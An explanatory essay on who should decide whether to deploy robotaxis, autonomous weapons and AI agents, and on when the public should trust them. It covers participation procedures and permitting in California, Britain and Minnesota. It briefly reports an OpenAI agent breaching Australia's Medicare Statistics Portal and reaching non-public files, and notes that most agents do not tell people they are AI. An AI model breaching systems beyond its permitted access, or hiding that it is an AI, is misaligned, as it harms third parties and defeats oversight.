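# The public's role in deploying autonomous systems, and when society should trust them

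## Autonomous systems, the public and the meaning of trust

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions in the world without a person directing each one. Landmines are an old example, but most of the argument today is about deploying newer systems, such as driverless taxis and AI software that works online. Deploying a system means putting it to work among people who are not involved in developing it. These people bear part of the risk, but few of them had any say in the decision, and hardly any can check whether the system is safe. A resident who cannot inspect a driverless car has to take somebody's word that it is safe, and whether that is reasonable depends partly on who decided to deploy the car and on what evidence.

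### Three systems

A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers with no driver on board. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, was running them in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", it must also be capable of doing this safely and legally in the places and circumstances where it will drive, so the same car could pass in one city and fail in another. Much of the public argument over robotaxis is about what counts as acceptably safe. The Act defines "safely" only as to "an acceptably safe standard", though it requires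 the minister to have regard to a separate statement of safety principles.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors detect heat, movement, a shape or a radar signature, and a match with a general "target profile" triggers the strike. Mines work this way, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until a target appears) and the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles. None of this requires AI. A missile that only steers itself towards a target a person has already picked falls outside the definition. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships,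 mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them. Mines are the exception. The ICRC also sees armies moving towards more kinds of target and more offensive uses.

These two definitions differ on supervision. Under the British Act, a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is watching the road, ready to take the wheel, whereas under the other definition a missile-defence gun is still an autonomous weapon when an operator is ready to call off the shot. The broader definition at the top of this section usefully covers both, but as a result the public can learn very little from the word "autonomous" alone about how much human control remains.

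AI agents are the third example. An agent is a program, usually running on a large language model, that pursues a goal a user has set by taking actions on a computer, such as opening websites, running code or sending messages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with vague instructions. The ability to change things outside the conversation matters most to outsiders, because it means an agent can do harm itself, whereas a chatbot often does harm only when a person acts on what it wrote. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached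 both public and non-public files. Most of the agents in the index also do not, by default, tell the people they deal with that they are AI, so those people may not know there is a system to complain about.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's criteria and tests, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. It describes scales for grading their autonomy, including one that researchers adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. It also distinguishes autonomy, how far an agent acts without its user, from capability, how well it performs. A program that performs poorly can still run unattended.

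### Who is affected

An autonomous system affects people in at least four positions: users, who choose it; bystanders, who are exposed to its actions without having chosen to use it; workers, who may lose income or jobs to it; and citizens, whose government permits it, whether or not they ever encounter it. Robotaxis show how much these positions can differ.

Riders have the clearest reason to want the service. Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a company blog post, reports hundreds of thousands of riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa since the service opened there earlier in the year. It also quotes the founder of a San Diego seniors' foundation on how the cars help older people stay independent. Companies naturally quote people who praise them, but anyone who has watched a parent give up driving will find this benefit easy to believe.

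San Diego also supplied a video of a Waymo car stuck on the trolley tracks. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, brings it up in a piece for local climate advocates, who want safer streets, better transit and more public accountability. Nobody waiting for a trolley had hailed that car. A pedestrian, a cyclist or a trolley passenger gets none of the convenience directly and takes some of the risk, and cannot opt out short of staying off the street. (They might gain too, if the robotaxi drives better than the person it replaced. That is a question of evidence, and a large one.)

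The safest robotaxis may be the worst for drivers' livelihoods. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta blames Waymo's cars for lower pay. Drivers in Massachusetts had more leverage. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the *Boston Globe*, reports that labour leaders, including a union representing over 70,000 gig workers, met the state's economic development secretary. The governor's office then dropped a provision that would have amounted to an operating permit for companies like Waymo. The decision protected drivers, but it also settled the matter, for now, for older people who wanted a ride and for pedestrians, whose safety could have improved or worsened.

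Citizens at large have an interest in the overall balance of benefits and harms, which is the hardest interest to assess. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer and transport consultant whom Wilkins quotes, said that policymakers struggle to choose a direction until they know the total effect on society. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of expert workshops, makes a similar point about self-driving trucks. The trucks could reward shareholders and ease congestion for everybody while harming truck drivers and their families, without violating anyone's legal rights. The drivers would then have no grounds to sue afterwards, so they could object only before or during the decision.

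Different people fill the same roles for the other two systems. Civilians near a battlefield are the bystanders of an autonomous weapon, and they are often foreign citizens with no vote in the country that fielded it. In the Medicare case, the bystander was a government department that had not installed the system or hired anyone involved.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, whatever you think of it. Suppose you go away for a week and leave a key with a neighbour who has agreed to water the plants. If you do so because your flight leaves in an hour and nobody else is home, while half suspecting that the neighbour will read your post, you are relying on the neighbour. Trust is accepting vulnerability in the belief that the other party will keep to what you expect. You trust the neighbour if you hand over the key believing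 they will water the plants and leave the post alone, knowing that you could be wrong and would suffer for it. Trustworthiness is the actual capacity to keep to what people expect in a stated context, so whether the neighbour is careful and discreet does not depend on your opinion. The context matters because someone who looks after plants well may be bad at looking after a dog.

Pedestrians who cross in front of a robotaxi rely on its brakes, but they may distrust the company and the whole idea of driverless cars and cross only because they have to. So seeing a city's residents calmly cross in front of robotaxis is weak evidence that they trust the cars and no evidence that they should. Topcu and colleagues warn that people faced with an unreliable or opaque system may refuse to use it, mistrust it or over-trust it, and over-trust can be the most dangerous of these. A campaign that simply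 raised trust in a bad system would leave everybody worse off. Trust is worth having when it is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it and that it would fall if the system became less trustworthy.

### The participation spectrum

The influence affected people have over a deployment depends a good deal on what the authority in charge offers them. The usual scale for this is the five-step spectrum from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body for people who run public consultations. Each step comes with a promise to the public.

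| Step | What the authority promises | A familiar procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To keep people informed | A fact sheet or website |
| Consult | To listen, acknowledge concerns and report how the input affected the decision | A public comment period |
| Involve | To make sure the options it develops directly reflect people's concerns | A series of workshops |
| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on solutions and follow it as far as possible | A citizens' advisory committee |
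| Empower | To carry out what the public decides | A binding ballot |

The names of the lower steps make them sound a little more participatory than they are. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service tells its staff in *Spectrum of engagement*, its guidance on the scale, that informing people gives them no opportunity to participate. Informing is on the scale as a reminder that the public sometimes cannot influence a decision, and that officials should be honest when this is the case. Consulting means asking people for their views, usually at set points, with no real dialogue. Involving brings people in early and repeatedly, and collaborating lets them help design the process, but in both cases the agency still makes the decision. Only the last step gives the public the decision, and the Service notes that American agencies generally may not delegate their authority in that way.

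A procedure's position on the scale depends on what the authority does with the result. IAP2 lists citizens' juries, small panels of residents who hear evidence and deliberate, under "empower", but a jury that can only make recommendations belongs at least one level lower because the authority still makes the decision. A higher level is not always better. IAP2's Australasian branch treats every level as legitimate, depending on the goals, the time, the resources and how worried people are, and emphasises the promise made to the public. IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* reports that practitioners in Canada want those promises to be stronger and have doubts about the words "consult" and "empower". For AI, the lower levels have been the norm. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) found that national consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States did little to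 involve the public, let alone empower it.

The spectrum also leaves out influence that people gain without being invited, because it grades only what an authority offers. The Massachusetts drivers had numbers, votes and, unlike most bystanders, a union. They got a meeting without waiting for an invitation, and they won.

### How the question arose

People argued over these questions well before robotaxis existed. In the 1970s governments and utilities in many countries planned nuclear power stations as largely technical matters, and residents objected that they had never agreed to bear the risk of an accident. Austria held a national referendum on nuclear power in November 1978, when its first plant, at Zwentendorf, was already built. The no vote won by less than one percentage point, and the plant never opened. Genetically modified crops revived the dispute in the 1990s, especially in Europe,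 where shoppers saw a benefit for seed companies and farmers but little for themselves. The British government sponsored a national debate in 2003, with hundreds of local meetings, and most participants were uneasy or hostile. Ministers still approved one modified maize in principle the next year, though its owner soon withdrew it. Austria's referendum was at the last step of the spectrum, while Britain's debate was nearer the second.

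Self-driving cars arrived more quietly. Nevada passed a law allowing them on its roads in 2011. Britain authorised public testing in 2013, and an Act of 2018 made insurers liable for damage, as Truck and Bus Builder's *The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2025) recounts, but the rules allowed little beyond driver-assistance features and tightly controlled demonstrations. The fuller Act of 2024 followed a public consultation. By then, companies had been running road trials in several American states for years, and many residents first learned of them by seeing the cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a bystander in the sense above, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

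The trials ended up on public streets because of what Topcu and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg dilemma: nobody should deploy these systems at scale without proper assurance that they are safe, but nobody can complete that assurance without deploying them at scale. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from exposing people who have not volunteered. The evidence also goes out of date, because the software and the places where it runs both change. A robotaxi may get new software next month, so an engineer can't sign it off and then inspect it only now and then, as with a bridge.

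In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, although campaigners counted 98 states in favour or open to it. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. An expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, but states have put off deciding whether it will be binding. Companies are developing AI agents faster than states are negotiating treaties. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 were released or substantially updated during 2024 and 2025. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI to reveal it, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company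 had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

These disputes involve three questions. Who should decide whether to deploy a system among people who never chose it? What safety and conduct may those people demand of it? And when should they trust it, given what anyone can find out about the system and the company behind it?

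## Arguments for and against giving the public a say

Most of the arguments about who should decide on a deployment come from older disputes over chemicals, waste sites and nuclear power. Daniel Fiorino, then a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, gave the version that later writers usually start from. In *Citizen Participation and Environmental Risk* (1990), Fiorino objected that the standard ways of evaluating risk reflect technocratic values more than democratic ones, and surveyed five procedures through which lay people could influence a decision, among them public hearings and citizens' review panels. The article also offers three reasons for involving lay people at all, which Kiss (2014), in *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?*, summarises. They work roughly like this:

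| Reason | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Normative: authorities owe people a say | In a democracy, people have a right to share in decisions that affect their lives. Leaving a risk decision to experts denies them that share. | The public should take part, even if the decision comes out no better. |
| Substantive: a public say improves decisions | Lay judgements about risk can be as sound as those of experts. Lay people also notice problems and solutions that experts miss. | The public should take part because the decision will be better. |
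| Instrumental: a public say makes decisions stick | People resist decisions that they regard as illegitimate. They accept a decision more readily if they had a part in it. | The public should take part because the decision will meet less resistance. |

Elections complicate the normative reason. British voters chose the Parliament that passed the Automated Vehicles Act, so in a sense they have already had a say. Kiss answers that representation can become a competition between elites with no public discussion of the issues, and few people do pick an MP for a view on driverless cars. But this doesn't establish whether people are owed a hearing, a veto or just a better Parliament. *Public participation in the making of science policy* argues that scholars of science and society defend participation unsatisfactorily because they lost touch with political philosophy. The normative reason is most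 persuasive where no elected body has decided anything, as when a company releases an AI agent on its own authority.

The substantive reason depends on facts, so it may hold for some decisions and not others. People who use a street every day know things about it that a developer may not, such as where children cut across after school. They also raise different issues. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analysed written answers from 4,860 people in Britain and 1,890 in America about what self-driving vehicles brought to mind and why anyone should or should not develop them. The answers tended to put safety first, more often as a worry than as a hope, and many people did not share developers' expectations of how the cars and other road users would interact. Involving the public would therefore probably change which issues are considered. To find out whether it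 would also improve decisions, someone would have to compare decisions that involved the public with similar ones that did not.

The instrumental reason isn't enough on its own. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, give the example of agencies that promote participation because it helps them avoid costly legal challenges. An agency with no other motive should switch to an advertising campaign or a month of free rides if that prevented lawsuits more cheaply, whether or not the system was safe. Stilgoe and Cohen (2021), in *Rejecting acceptance*, describe a dominant model of public engagement on self-driving vehicles that comes close to this, in which awareness leads to acceptance and acceptance to adoption. They object that the model treats the public as users and not as citizens. A citizen may want to discuss whether the city should have the cars at all.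 Even a real consultation doesn't remove the problem. Andy Stirling argues in *"Opening up" and "closing down"* that officials can use public participation to justify a choice as easily as they can use expert analysis.

Persuasion may not even work. An earlier article by Fiorino, *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), reviews research on where to put hazardous waste facilities. In a survey of five Massachusetts towns, offers of compensation had almost no effect on people's willingness to accept a facility. The proposal with the largest effect was to let local officials and residents carry out regular safety inspections. A Wyoming survey likewise found compensation less effective than good information and the opportunity to participate. Because these were survey answers, a town that liked the idea of inspections might still have opposed an actual facility. But the pattern suggests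 that people wanted some control over the risk, which compensation and persuasion don't give them.

### Risks that people did not choose

Fiorino's reasons apply to almost any public decision about risk. Bystanders to an autonomous system have a further complaint, because somebody else has put them in danger without asking. For robotaxis, the argument is:

1. Deploying robotaxis exposes pedestrians, cyclists and other road users to a risk of serious harm.
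2. These people did not agree to the risk and cannot reasonably avoid it.
3. Anyone who imposes such a risk owes the people exposed a chance to refuse it or, if that is impossible, a fair say in whether and how it goes ahead.
4. No company can get permission from everyone on the street.
5. So the company, and the authority that permits it, owe bystanders a fair say.

The argument for giving the public a say is strongest for cars that are still under test. A self-driving car has to learn on real roads, so developers use the roads as their laboratories, as Stilgoe puts it in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*. Medical researchers who test a new drug normally need the consent of everyone who takes it, but nobody asked for the consent of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in 2018.

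Taken at face value, the third premise would also rule out many ordinary activities. A teenager who passes a driving test exposes pedestrians to a risk they did not choose, yet towns don't hold public hearings on new drivers. One answer is that the public decided about human drivers long ago, through laws on licences, insurance and speed limits, and that driverless cars are different enough to need their own decision. The risk also differs in scale, because a software fault may affect every robotaxi in a fleet at once, while a bad driver affects only one car.

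The first premise is also open to doubt. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, a pedestrian's total risk falls, and it seems odd to demand a say in becoming safer. But someone has to show that the risk has fallen, and it can fall overall while rising for some people. A fleet might hit fewer pedestrians but more cyclists, and the cyclists' complaint would then stand. The argument weakens as the evidence of safety improves, provided the evidence covers the people who are complaining.

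A fair say for bystanders should at least be able to change the outcome, but it has to stop short of a veto. Kiss describes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a decision is legitimate only if everyone affected accepts it. Habermas thought real discussions could not meet the conditions for such agreement, and he used those conditions to judge how far real discussions fall short. Taken literally, a requirement of unanimity would let any one pedestrian stop robotaxis or buses from using a city street.

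### Shared responsibility

In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue that citizens should be able to make informed judgements about which kinds of AI system they want in their lives, and above all which they do not want, so that they can lobby their representatives. They also argue that if a society is to have confidence in the ethics of a class of systems, such as driverless cars, it should accept some collective responsibility for those ethics.

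Charisi and colleagues offer these as reasons for making the systems transparent to society at large. To argue from them for a public say, we must add that it is unfair to hold people responsible for a choice they had no part in. On this argument, a society that permits driverless cars shares responsibility for the rules the cars follow. People can fairly share that responsibility only if they were able to understand and influence the rules, so they should have that influence before the cars are on the road.

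One rule the public could help set is how much danger a car may create for pedestrians to protect its passengers. In surveys that Jean-François Bonnefon and two colleagues published in 2016, Americans approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that always protected their passengers. If customers alone decided, manufacturers would have good reason to build the protective car, which would put pedestrians in more danger. This seems to me the best argument for sharing responsibility with the public, since buyers would predictably make this decision badly.

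A company might use shared responsibility as an excuse and tell a crash victim that the city had approved the cars. But society can be responsible for the rules while the company remains responsible for faults. Charisi and colleagues mention a plan by Germany's transport ministry for a basic ethical policy, under which cars would put people before property and would not classify people by age or size, and the manufacturer would be liable. The argument that the public shares responsibility has less force for residents who opposed the cars and lost, and almost none for people who had no vote, including most of the civilians whom an autonomous weapon might endanger.

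### Expertise, delay, lobbies and local majorities

Fiorino groups the arguments for public participation as normative, substantive and instrumental. Webler and Tuler point out that opponents also make all three kinds of argument.

The most common objection is that the public lacks expertise. Most people cannot assess a robotaxi's software, and they may block a safe system because they fear it. In *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) discuss cases in which much of the public wants to restrict a technology that scientific experts consider safe, so a government has to choose between people's preferences and the best available knowledge. They think that in most politically prominent cases people process the evidence in line with their cultural or ideological outlook, which suggests that more information would not always change their minds.

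Experts have limits too. Engineers can estimate how many people a fleet will injure, but their training does not equip them to decide whether an older passenger's independence justifies an extra risk to cyclists. Fiorino describes a proposal by Harvey Brooks, who thought facts and values were too entangled in such disputes to separate. Brooks wanted experts to estimate the likely consequences and lay people to represent society's values, in continuing dialogue, and he preferred a jury or a citizens' commission to a referendum. Fiorino also reports Dorothy Nelkin's studies of disputes over a nuclear plant in upstate New York and a runway in Boston, where calling in experts did not end the argument. Lay people trusted the experts who supported their own position instead of judging what they were told neutrally.

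Delay is a more serious objection when a system is safer than what it replaces, because people die in the meantime whom the system could have saved. RAND, an American research institute, has estimated that holding driverless cars back until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. A few months of consultation would lead to far fewer, and to none if the cars turned out to be no safer than human drivers, which is often the point in dispute. Fiorino accepts that closed decisions are generally quicker than open ones, and that the openness of the American system may have delayed action on toxic chemicals. He blames the form of participation more than the amount, since American procedures encouraged people to prepare for lawsuits instead of solving problems together. Leaving people out can also cause delay. Austria finished building its nuclear plant before it held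 the vote that closed it, and an earlier vote would have been much cheaper.

Organised interests are often overrepresented when an authority consults the public. In the 1970s North Carolina used seventeen methods to involve people in planning against water pollution, including newsletters, slide shows and workshops. According to Fiorino, more than half of the participants represented an organised interest group, and participants overall had above-average socioeconomic status. Robotaxi companies can hire lobbyists and drivers have unions, but few pedestrians belong to a group that represents them.

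*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by the US National Academies, concedes that involving people without expertise costs money, because somebody must either train them or find others to speak for them. This is hardest for groups that are poorly organised or can't afford their own experts. The report nevertheless judges that leaving them out endangers both the quality of the analysis and the acceptability of the decision. It argues that deliberation, at its best, lets participants learn from one another rather than just compete for their own interests. That seems optimistic when any group can fill a meeting with its supporters. But lobbyists will still reach officials in private if there is no meeting, so the better remedy is to pay for unorganised people to attend, or to choose participants by lot.

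Finally, a local majority may deny a benefit to other people. Every region has to put its hazardous waste somewhere, but each town would prefer that it go to another. With robotaxis, the people denied the benefit may live in the same town. A blind resident stands to gain much more from the service than a neighbour with two cars, but residents with cars outnumber blind residents. This is a good reason not to give a simple local majority the last word, but not a good reason to ignore local people, who will meet the cars every day. Benjamin Barber, a democratic theorist Fiorino discusses, wanted participatory institutions to include safeguards for minority rights. A state government can also overrule a city, but this gives a share of the decision to voters who may never see a robotaxi, and no boundary includes exactly the people affected.

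### Autonomous weapons and the public conscience

Opponents of autonomous weapons make a bolder claim, that public opinion helps determine what is already legal. They rely on the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, and Martens proposed wording to protect people in cases the treaty did not cover. The modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, says that civilians and combatants in such cases remain protected by international law derived from established custom, "from the principles of humanity and from the dictates of public conscience".

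The argument against the weapons has four premises:

1. Apart from rules on mines and a few other devices, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the clause applies.
2. The clause forbids weapons that violate the dictates of public conscience.
3. Opinion polls reveal what those dictates are.
4. Most people in the polls oppose autonomous weapons.

If all four are true, the weapons are illegal. Lawyers disagree about the second. Some read the clause to mean only that the lack of a treaty banning a weapon does not make it lawful, while others think it makes public conscience a source of law in its own right. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. The public had protested against nuclear weapons for decades by then, but the court did not find them unlawful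 in every circumstance. *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) reports that Britain, the United States and NATO have held that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that no new treaty is necessary.

The polls do show opposition to autonomous weapons. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, found that 55% of 1,000 Americans surveyed opposed them. Ipsos, a polling company, told people that such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, and then asked: "How do you feel about the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in war?" Between November 2020 and January 2021, 61% of respondents across 28 countries were opposed and 21% in favour. Krause notes that 56.3% were opposed in Britain, slightly fewer than in earlier polls. Moral and ethical concerns were the leading reason, ahead of lack of accountability, technical failure and illegality.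 Dislike of soldiers probably doesn't explain the British opposition, since 74% of people in a 2019 survey were confident that the armed forces act in the public's interest.

These questions were about the weapons in isolation. Michael Horowitz, another American political scientist, published experiments in 2016 that gave respondents some context. According to Krause, opposition among Americans to developing the weapons dropped by nearly 20 percentage points if adversaries were also developing them, and by ten points if the weapons were a "military necessity". It also fell significantly if a blanket ban would put American forces at risk.

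Governments have moved more slowly than campaigners hoped. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported agreement on a text in September 2026. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, though such resolutions are not binding. UN secretary-general António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting treaty negotiations, and he asked the November conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations, without success. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement to keep talking until 2028 a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that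 the glass might be half empty, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Horowitz's results weaken the legal argument, but some do so more than others. People can consistently oppose the weapons but want them if an enemy has them. A treaty that both sides kept would remove their reason for wanting them, so the 20-point drop counts much more against one country giving up the weapons alone than against a treaty. The drop for military necessity is harder to reconcile with the legal argument. A dictate of conscience should hold even when it is inconvenient, as the ban on torture is supposed to, but for about one respondent in ten it did not. The clause also protects civilians and combatants on every side, while the poll about the safety of American troops sampled only one side's public.

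Public opinion on autonomous weapons may change for reasons unrelated to war. Krause cites a Chatham House paper which suggests that the spread of commercial autonomous systems could make military ones seem normal. Polls shouldn't settle the law, because a decade of good experiences with robotaxis might then make an illegal weapon legal. They are better evidence for the political claim that governments that refuse to negotiate disagree with much of the public, and they would be stronger evidence if respondents heard both sides before answering.

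## Hearings, comment periods and council votes

A robotaxi company usually needs permission from more than one level of government before it can charge for rides. In the United States, the federal government sets standards for vehicle design, and states decide who may drive on their roads and on what terms. Cities manage the streets and run the fire departments, and their residents encounter the cars every day, but cities often have the least authority over their operation. Residents can speak at a hearing, submit a written comment or lobby an elected official, but their influence depends on whether the official they address can refuse permission.

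### California and pre-emption

Under the rules that applied in California in 2023, a company went through four steps:

1. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave it a permit to test cars with a safety driver at the wheel.
2. The DMV gave it a permit to test with nobody at the wheel. The company had to notify the local authorities in writing, but did not need their agreement.
3. The DMV gave it a deployment permit, which let members of the public use the cars.
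4. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates private passenger services, gave it a permit to carry passengers and charge them. Anyone could protest against the application within 20 days. Commission staff then drafted a decision and took comments on it, and the commissioners, whom the governor appoints, voted at a public meeting.

Residents got their main formal opening at the fourth step, when the cars had already been on their streets for years.

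A city could protest too, but it could not refuse the permit, because of pre-emption, a rule by which a higher level of government bars a lower one from regulating a matter. A statute may state this explicitly, or a court may infer it because a local rule conflicts with state law or because the state has taken over the whole subject. California's Vehicle Code explicitly bars cities from making their own rules on matters it covers unless it allows them to. This has a good practical justification, since a car may cross several city boundaries in an hour and could hardly follow different rules in each. But it also means that people can persuade an entire city council without affecting the permit. Californian cities do mostly keep control of property they own. Waymo needed permission to serve San Francisco's airport, which the city owns, and did not get it until 2025.

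San Francisco tested the system in August 2023, when Waymo and its rival Cruise wanted to charge fares at any hour throughout the city. The city's transport agencies and fire department objected. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, counted 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars had got in firefighters' way. The commission postponed the vote twice, held a session on emergency services, and on 10 August listened to more than six hours of public comment. Taxi drivers and safety campaigners spoke against the companies, while blind residents were among those who spoke for them. The commissioners then approved both applications by three votes to one. One of the three, John Reynolds, had been a lawyer for Cruise. Reynolds acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but believed that the technology could make roads safer. (Cruise lost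 its permits less than three months later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.)

San Francisco struggled partly because its complaint did not fit the procedure. The commission's goals for its robotaxi programme, set in 2020, were to protect passengers, extend the benefits to everyone, including disabled people, improve transport in disadvantaged areas and cut emissions. They did not include protecting people outside the car, such as firefighters stuck behind a stationary one. Nor could objectors use a protest to reargue policy that the commission had already settled. The better time to demand those protections was 2020, when the commission was writing the rules, but few residents had seen a driverless taxi then, and fewer still would have spent an afternoon discussing one. When Waymo wanted to expand to Los Angeles in 2024, commission staff approved the change over local protests,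 without a vote by the commissioners.

Cities are still asking for more power. In September 2026 San Diego's council passed a resolution calling for local control, according to The San Diego Voice & Viewpoint's *City Council Passes Resolution Calling for Local Control Over Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, notes that driverless taxis had made headlines in the preceding months for impeding first responders. San Francisco's fire chief had made the same complaint three years earlier. The resolution is a request to legislators in Sacramento, and Waymo can go on operating in San Diego whether or not they agree.

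### Britain's national scheme

Britain decided the principle first and is filling in the details afterwards. The government's law-reform advisers ran three rounds of consultation between 2018 and 2021 and received about 400 written responses. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Once the whole scheme is in force, which the government has planned for the second half of 2027, it will work roughly like this:

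1. The transport secretary publishes a statement of safety principles, after consulting organisations that represent the industry, road users and road-safety campaigners. Parliament can reject it. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.
2. A company applies for authorisation of its vehicle. If the vehicle passes the self-driving test, the company takes legal responsibility for how it drives.
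3. An operator gets a licence to run vehicles with nobody on board in charge.
4. The operator gets a permit for the passenger service itself. Ministers must first consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that it would substantially affect. If the service resembles a taxi or minicab, they also need the consent of the local authority that licenses taxis.

Step four gives local government a veto, which is surprising in a national scheme and which San Francisco never had. In London the licensing authority is Transport for London, whose chair is the mayor, so Londoners who dislike robotaxis can hold an elected official responsible. Residents have no right to a hearing of their own, though. They can answer the transport department's consultations, such as the one on the permits in summer 2025, but a paper on permit conditions is much easier for a company's lawyers to read than for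 ordinary road users such as cyclists. They can also press their councillors.

### Minnesota, where the law is silent

Minnesota has no specific law on driverless cars, and people disagree about whether companies can operate them there. Most of the state's driving laws assume a driver who can take responsibility after a crash or when the police stop the car. Some Minneapolis council members think companies can put driverless cars on the road because no law forbids it. State senator Scott Dibble, who is drafting a statewide bill, thinks the cars can't operate until a law provides for them, as MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports.

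Legislators of both parties agreed in spring 2026 that Minnesota needed rules, but they disagreed about safety and the effect on the local economy, and no bill passed. They also disagreed about pre-emption, in which state law overrides city rules. Opponents argued that cities would lose the ability to deal with local safety concerns, according to MinneapoliMedia's *Minneapolis Moves to Regulate Driverless Vehicles Before Waymo Arrives*. It is unclear whether cities have that ability now, because Minnesota's traffic code applies uniformly across the state and bars cities from adopting conflicting rules. A company could therefore ask a court to strike down a city's ordinance even though the state has never legislated on robotaxis.

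| | California | Great Britain | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who permits a robotaxi service | Two state agencies | National ministers | Nobody specifically |
| What a city can do | Protest, and control its own property | Refuse consent to a taxi-like service | Pass an ordinance that a court or the state may overturn |
| Where residents can intervene | Protests, comments and public meetings of the utilities commission | National consultations, and pressure on councillors | City hearings, and lobbying of the council, mayor and legislature |

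### Minneapolis in 2026

Residents of Minneapolis learned from the news in November 2025 that Waymo was about to start testing there. The company had told the mayor's administration a week earlier, but nobody had told the council or the public, according to *Ward 2 Updates*, council member Robin Wonsley's newsletter to constituents (Wonsley, 2025). This fell short of "inform", the lowest level of the participation spectrum. Wonsley compared the situation to the arrival of Uber and Lyft a decade earlier, after which the city had spent years catching up.

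Wonsley and other progressives on the council proposed an ordinance that would require robotaxi companies to get a licence from the city and put a "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every car. The monitor would need a driving licence and would have to be paid at least the minimum wage. The rules would start in October 2027, which Wonsley said would give the council time to adjust them as it learned more about safety and jobs.

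At the public hearing on 22 September, several rideshare drivers said they feared for their jobs. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, said the earnings pay for the family's needs and go to local businesses. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, described drivers suddenly cancelling rides and wondered whether blindness was the reason. Other blind residents, especially those with service animals, had told Salisbury that they also struggled to get rides. Poor transport keeps some disabled people out of work. Some speakers cited Waymo's crash data from other cities, and others said they had ridden in Ubers and Lyfts whose drivers broke traffic rules.

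Several speakers doubted that the cars were safe. Phoenix Stremski, who owns a Tesla and uses its autonomous features most of the time, said it had tried to drive into a 15-foot ditch during road construction season. This first-hand account is weak evidence about Waymo's cars, because it concerns another company's car, whose owner is expected to take over when necessary. Wonsley's examples were more relevant because they involved Waymo cars, which had caused traffic jams, obstructed first responders and passed stopped school buses in other cities. Council members heard all this before they had the staff report on safety and job losses, which they expected in October.

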